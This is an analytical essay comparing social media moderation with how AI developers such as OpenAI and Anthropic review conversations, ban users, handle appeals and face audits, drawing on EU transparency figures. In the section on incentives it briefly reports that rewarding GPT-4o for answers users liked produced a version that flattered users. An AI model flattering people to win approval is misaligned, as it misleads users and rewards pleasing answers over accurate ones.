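No AI developer publishes the figures an outsider would need to calculate the ratio of reviewers to users for its chatbot. Meta, Google and Microsoft publish moderator numbers for their social media platforms but not for their chatbots. A usable ratio would require counts of reviewers and users from the same region over the same months.

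At TikTok's ratio of reviewers to users, OpenAI would need about 3,700 reviewers for the 185.6 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month, and nearly 18,000 for its 900 million weekly users worldwide. OpenAI need not aim for those numbers, because a harmful reply from ChatGPT usually reaches one person, while a video can reach millions before a moderator sees it. But chatbot conversations can take longer to review. Two weeks of conversation may take an hour to read, while a reviewer can watch a short video in under a minute.

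### Who starts a case

Anyone with a Facebook account can report a post, including people who just scrolled past it. They can report it for breaking Facebook's own rules or, in the EU, as illegal content. Only reports of illegal content have to appear separately in DSA figures, and they lead to very few of the actions platforms take. The table uses totals from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

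| Platform, July–December 2025 | Actions after a notice of illegal content | Actions the platform counts as its own initiative | Share begun by notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 96,113 | 258.7 million | 0.04% |
| Facebook | 156,329 | 171.8 million | 0.09% |
| Instagram | 89,751 | 55.9 million | 0.16% |
| X | 389,017 | 20.9 million | 1.8% |

Users must begin a larger share of cases than the table suggests, because Meta appears to count removals that follow an ordinary in-app report as its own initiative. In the part of its Facebook report on own-initiative removals, Meta writes that reviewers work on "a blend of user reports and content surfaced by our technology". Nobody outside the company can tell how much larger the share is. Spam and fake accounts also inflate the totals. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, nearly all for what it calls account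 integrity.

Post removals give a better idea of where people are still needed. On Facebook in the same months, software made 99% of the removals for spam and 68% of those for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, but 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Whether a post is a threat often depends on who is speaking to whom, so a friend of the target may recognise a threat that software misses.

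Chatbot conversations lack the friends and passers-by who might see a social media post. This matters most for threats of violence, where social media companies have relied most on human judgement. OpenAI does have one advantage in that it can examine the whole exchange, whereas a social media moderator who sees a single angry post may know nothing about what came before it.

The DSA figures need to be read with care. Platforms report to the EU in both summary reports and a public database of individual decisions, and the two should match. Trujillo and colleagues found that X's summary report listed 20.87 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative, while the database contained none. LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube reported many times more such actions in their summaries than in the database. X also listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. So a legal duty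 to publish figures will not by itself make OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures reliable.

### Contractors and chains of command

AI developers have copied social media companies in using outside review firms, but have not published how many people those firms supply. Meta is now moving away from such firms. It plans to keep people for the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against closed accounts and reports to police. This would bring Meta closer to how OpenAI describes its own review, in which software sorts most conversations and a small team decides the most serious cases.

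At Facebook, some people who enforced the rules answered to executives with other priorities. Engineers working on abuse belonged to an organisation that had grown out of the user growth team, and the staff who wrote the content rules worked in the department that dealt with governments. In a December 2020 internal memo, a data scientist complained that the company routinely made exceptions for powerful people.

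The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs describe a similar conflict at OpenAI, though the company denies that politics or public relations play any part in referrals. OpenAI's structure differs from that of the social media companies. It has placed much of its operations staff in customer support and its model safety staff under research, and neither department lobbies governments.

Social media companies have checked new features for risk before launch, much as AI developers check new models. For years, people did almost all of these reviews at Meta. By May 2025 the company was planning to hand them largely to AI, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), an NPR report published by WYSU. If the change lets risky features through, reviewers will later see the resulting problems in user reports.

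### Remedies and appeals

Removing a post stops new people from seeing it. Facebook can also use matching software to find and remove copies of a known post, and it trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. These measures don't change what the next person writes, whereas an AI developer that retrains its model changes the model's replies in every similar conversation, for better or worse.

Both kinds of company close accounts, and here a direct comparison is possible.

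| | Facebook, EU, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 3.8 million | 398,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 closures | 35 | 35 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 23% | 11% |

The matching appeal rates are probably a coincidence. Facebook's higher rate of successful appeals is as ambiguous as the recent rise in Anthropic's success rate. Across all platforms covered by the DSA, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the companies' own channels and won about 30% of the time, according to the European Commission.

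Facebook also lets people ask for another review when it rejects their report. In the first half of 2025 it received 1.94 million such requests about ordinary posts and comments, and it then removed 190,252 items, almost one for every ten requests. The appeals that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are for users they have penalised. Neither company describes a way for a parent who reports a chatbot's answer to ask for a second review if the first reviewer sees nothing wrong with it. If AI developers reject valid complaints as often as Facebook does, they are missing many of them.

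Facebook's procedures may work less well in practice than its response times suggest, because fast decisions do little for people who cannot find or understand the reporting form. Its median time for acting on a notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours, and the median for deciding an appeal was 0.9 hours across Facebook and Instagram. But the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not meet the DSA's requirements, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

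### Outside checks

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review some of its hardest decisions. Meta funds the board through a trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, and the board was about to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. Disabling an account is the Meta penalty that most resembles a chatbot ban.

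EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook from such bodies in the first half of 2025. The bodies sided against Facebook in 295 of them (60%). Their rulings are not binding, and Meta reports that it carried out the decisions in 32% of disputes. These cases are few compared with the millions of appeals that Facebook handles itself. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that such bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases across platforms.

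A person banned from ChatGPT or Claude has fewer places to appeal than a person banned from a social media service. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparenzbericht* (2026) lists six services whose decisions the dispute body will review, all of them social media: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. No AI developer appears to have given an outside body the power to overturn its decisions about users.

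Independent audits are the check most likely to apply to both industries. Auditors examine Facebook and Instagram under the DSA, and Meta publishes their reports and its replies in its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. The same audit requirement will apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT search function from January 2027. The Commission found fault with Meta's reporting system despite these audits, so an audit can provide evidence but does not guarantee compliance.

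### Whether AI developers are repeating this history

People who say that AI developers are repeating social media's mistakes usually mean that the companies attract users first and protect them later. ChatGPT's rapid growth supports this criticism. Facebook took eight years to reach 900 million monthly users, while ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in less than four. OpenAI therefore had less than half as long to hire and train reviewers, write rules and learn from early errors.

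AI developers, like social media companies, have also announced reforms after harm became public. Facebook announced its 3,000 extra reviewers after killings appeared on live video. OpenAI announced parental controls after Adam Raine's parents sued and loosened its test for police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools after a public outcry. This timing is limited evidence, because airlines and hospitals also change their rules after disasters, and a reform that prevents a scandal seldom gets into the news. Cases in which staff had already asked for the change are more informative. Facebook's employees warned about its recommendation system, X's safety teams warned managers about AI-generated sexual images, and some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to call the Canadian police eight months before the shooting.

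A third similarity is what the companies reward. In 2017 Facebook began weighting emoji reactions, such as the angry face, five times as heavily as a "like" when deciding which posts to promote. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse, according to documents that Haugen disclosed. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. OpenAI made a comparable error when it rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users liked, which led to the update that made the model flatter users.

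Advertising may add to that pressure. Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI working on models and safety guidelines, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, she compared OpenAI's course to that of Facebook, which promised strong privacy protections and then weakened them. OpenAI has said that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig worries that the business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). She did not claim that OpenAI had already broken its promise about advertisements or cut safety staff to pay for growth.

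Willner joined Facebook when it already had a vast number of users but barely any written rules, whereas he took charge of trust and safety at OpenAI about nine months before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI could hire people who had already made the early mistakes elsewhere. Even with that experience, Willner left the post within eight months of the launch.

An AI developer can correct a fault for every user at once, while a social network has to find harmful posts one by one. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in four days. This is the best argument that AI developers will handle harm better than social media companies did. But Facebook could also change what billions of people saw by adjusting one weight in its ranking software, and it still left extra weight on the angry-face reaction for about three years. The ability to fix a problem quickly helps only if somebody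 with authority wants to use it. Retraining a model is also less certain to work than changing a ranking weight because, as Iyer warned, a capability can survive fine-tuning.

AI developers may also never need large teams of reviewers. Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's work on elections, argued in 2024 that language models could classify content by applying a written policy directly. A company could then change a rule and have software enforce it the same day, without retraining thousands of contractors. The two later founded a business that sells such software, so they have a stake in the idea, but they also know from experience how slowly large teams absorb a new rule.

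Meta is now trying AI content moderation on a huge scale. It says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). But employees told the Guardian that the software struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users have more trouble getting errors corrected. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their people (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

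Meta and its employees may both be right. If people make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, the software would make 87 by Meta's figures. But software is cheap, so the company might use it on three times as many cases. The total would then rise to 261 mistakes, with fewer people left to correct them. The average error rate could also fall while the rate for Danish or Tamil rises.

For AI developers, the mistakes that matter most are missed cases, and the social media record on these is discouraging. Trujillo and colleagues list the accuracy figures that platforms reported for their automated systems in late 2025. Facebook's systems had a precision of 96%, so nearly everything they flagged broke the rules, but a recall of 52%, so they caught only about half of all violations. A company that looked only at the posts its software removed would think the system almost perfect. Newer language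 models should do better, and Meta's claim that they find 10% more violations suggests that they do. But a 10% improvement on 52% would still leave more than four in ten violations undetected.

Facebook in 2017 is a poor guide to how many people OpenAI or Anthropic should employ. It needed thousands of reviewers partly because its software, unlike current models, could not interpret a sentence in context. Meta in 2026 is a closer match, because software makes most decisions and a shrinking staff handles the cases that could end in a police visit or a closed account. But Meta reached that position after nearly two decades of user reports, which it can use to find out what its software misses. A chatbot company receives very few reports from anyone except the person in the conversation.
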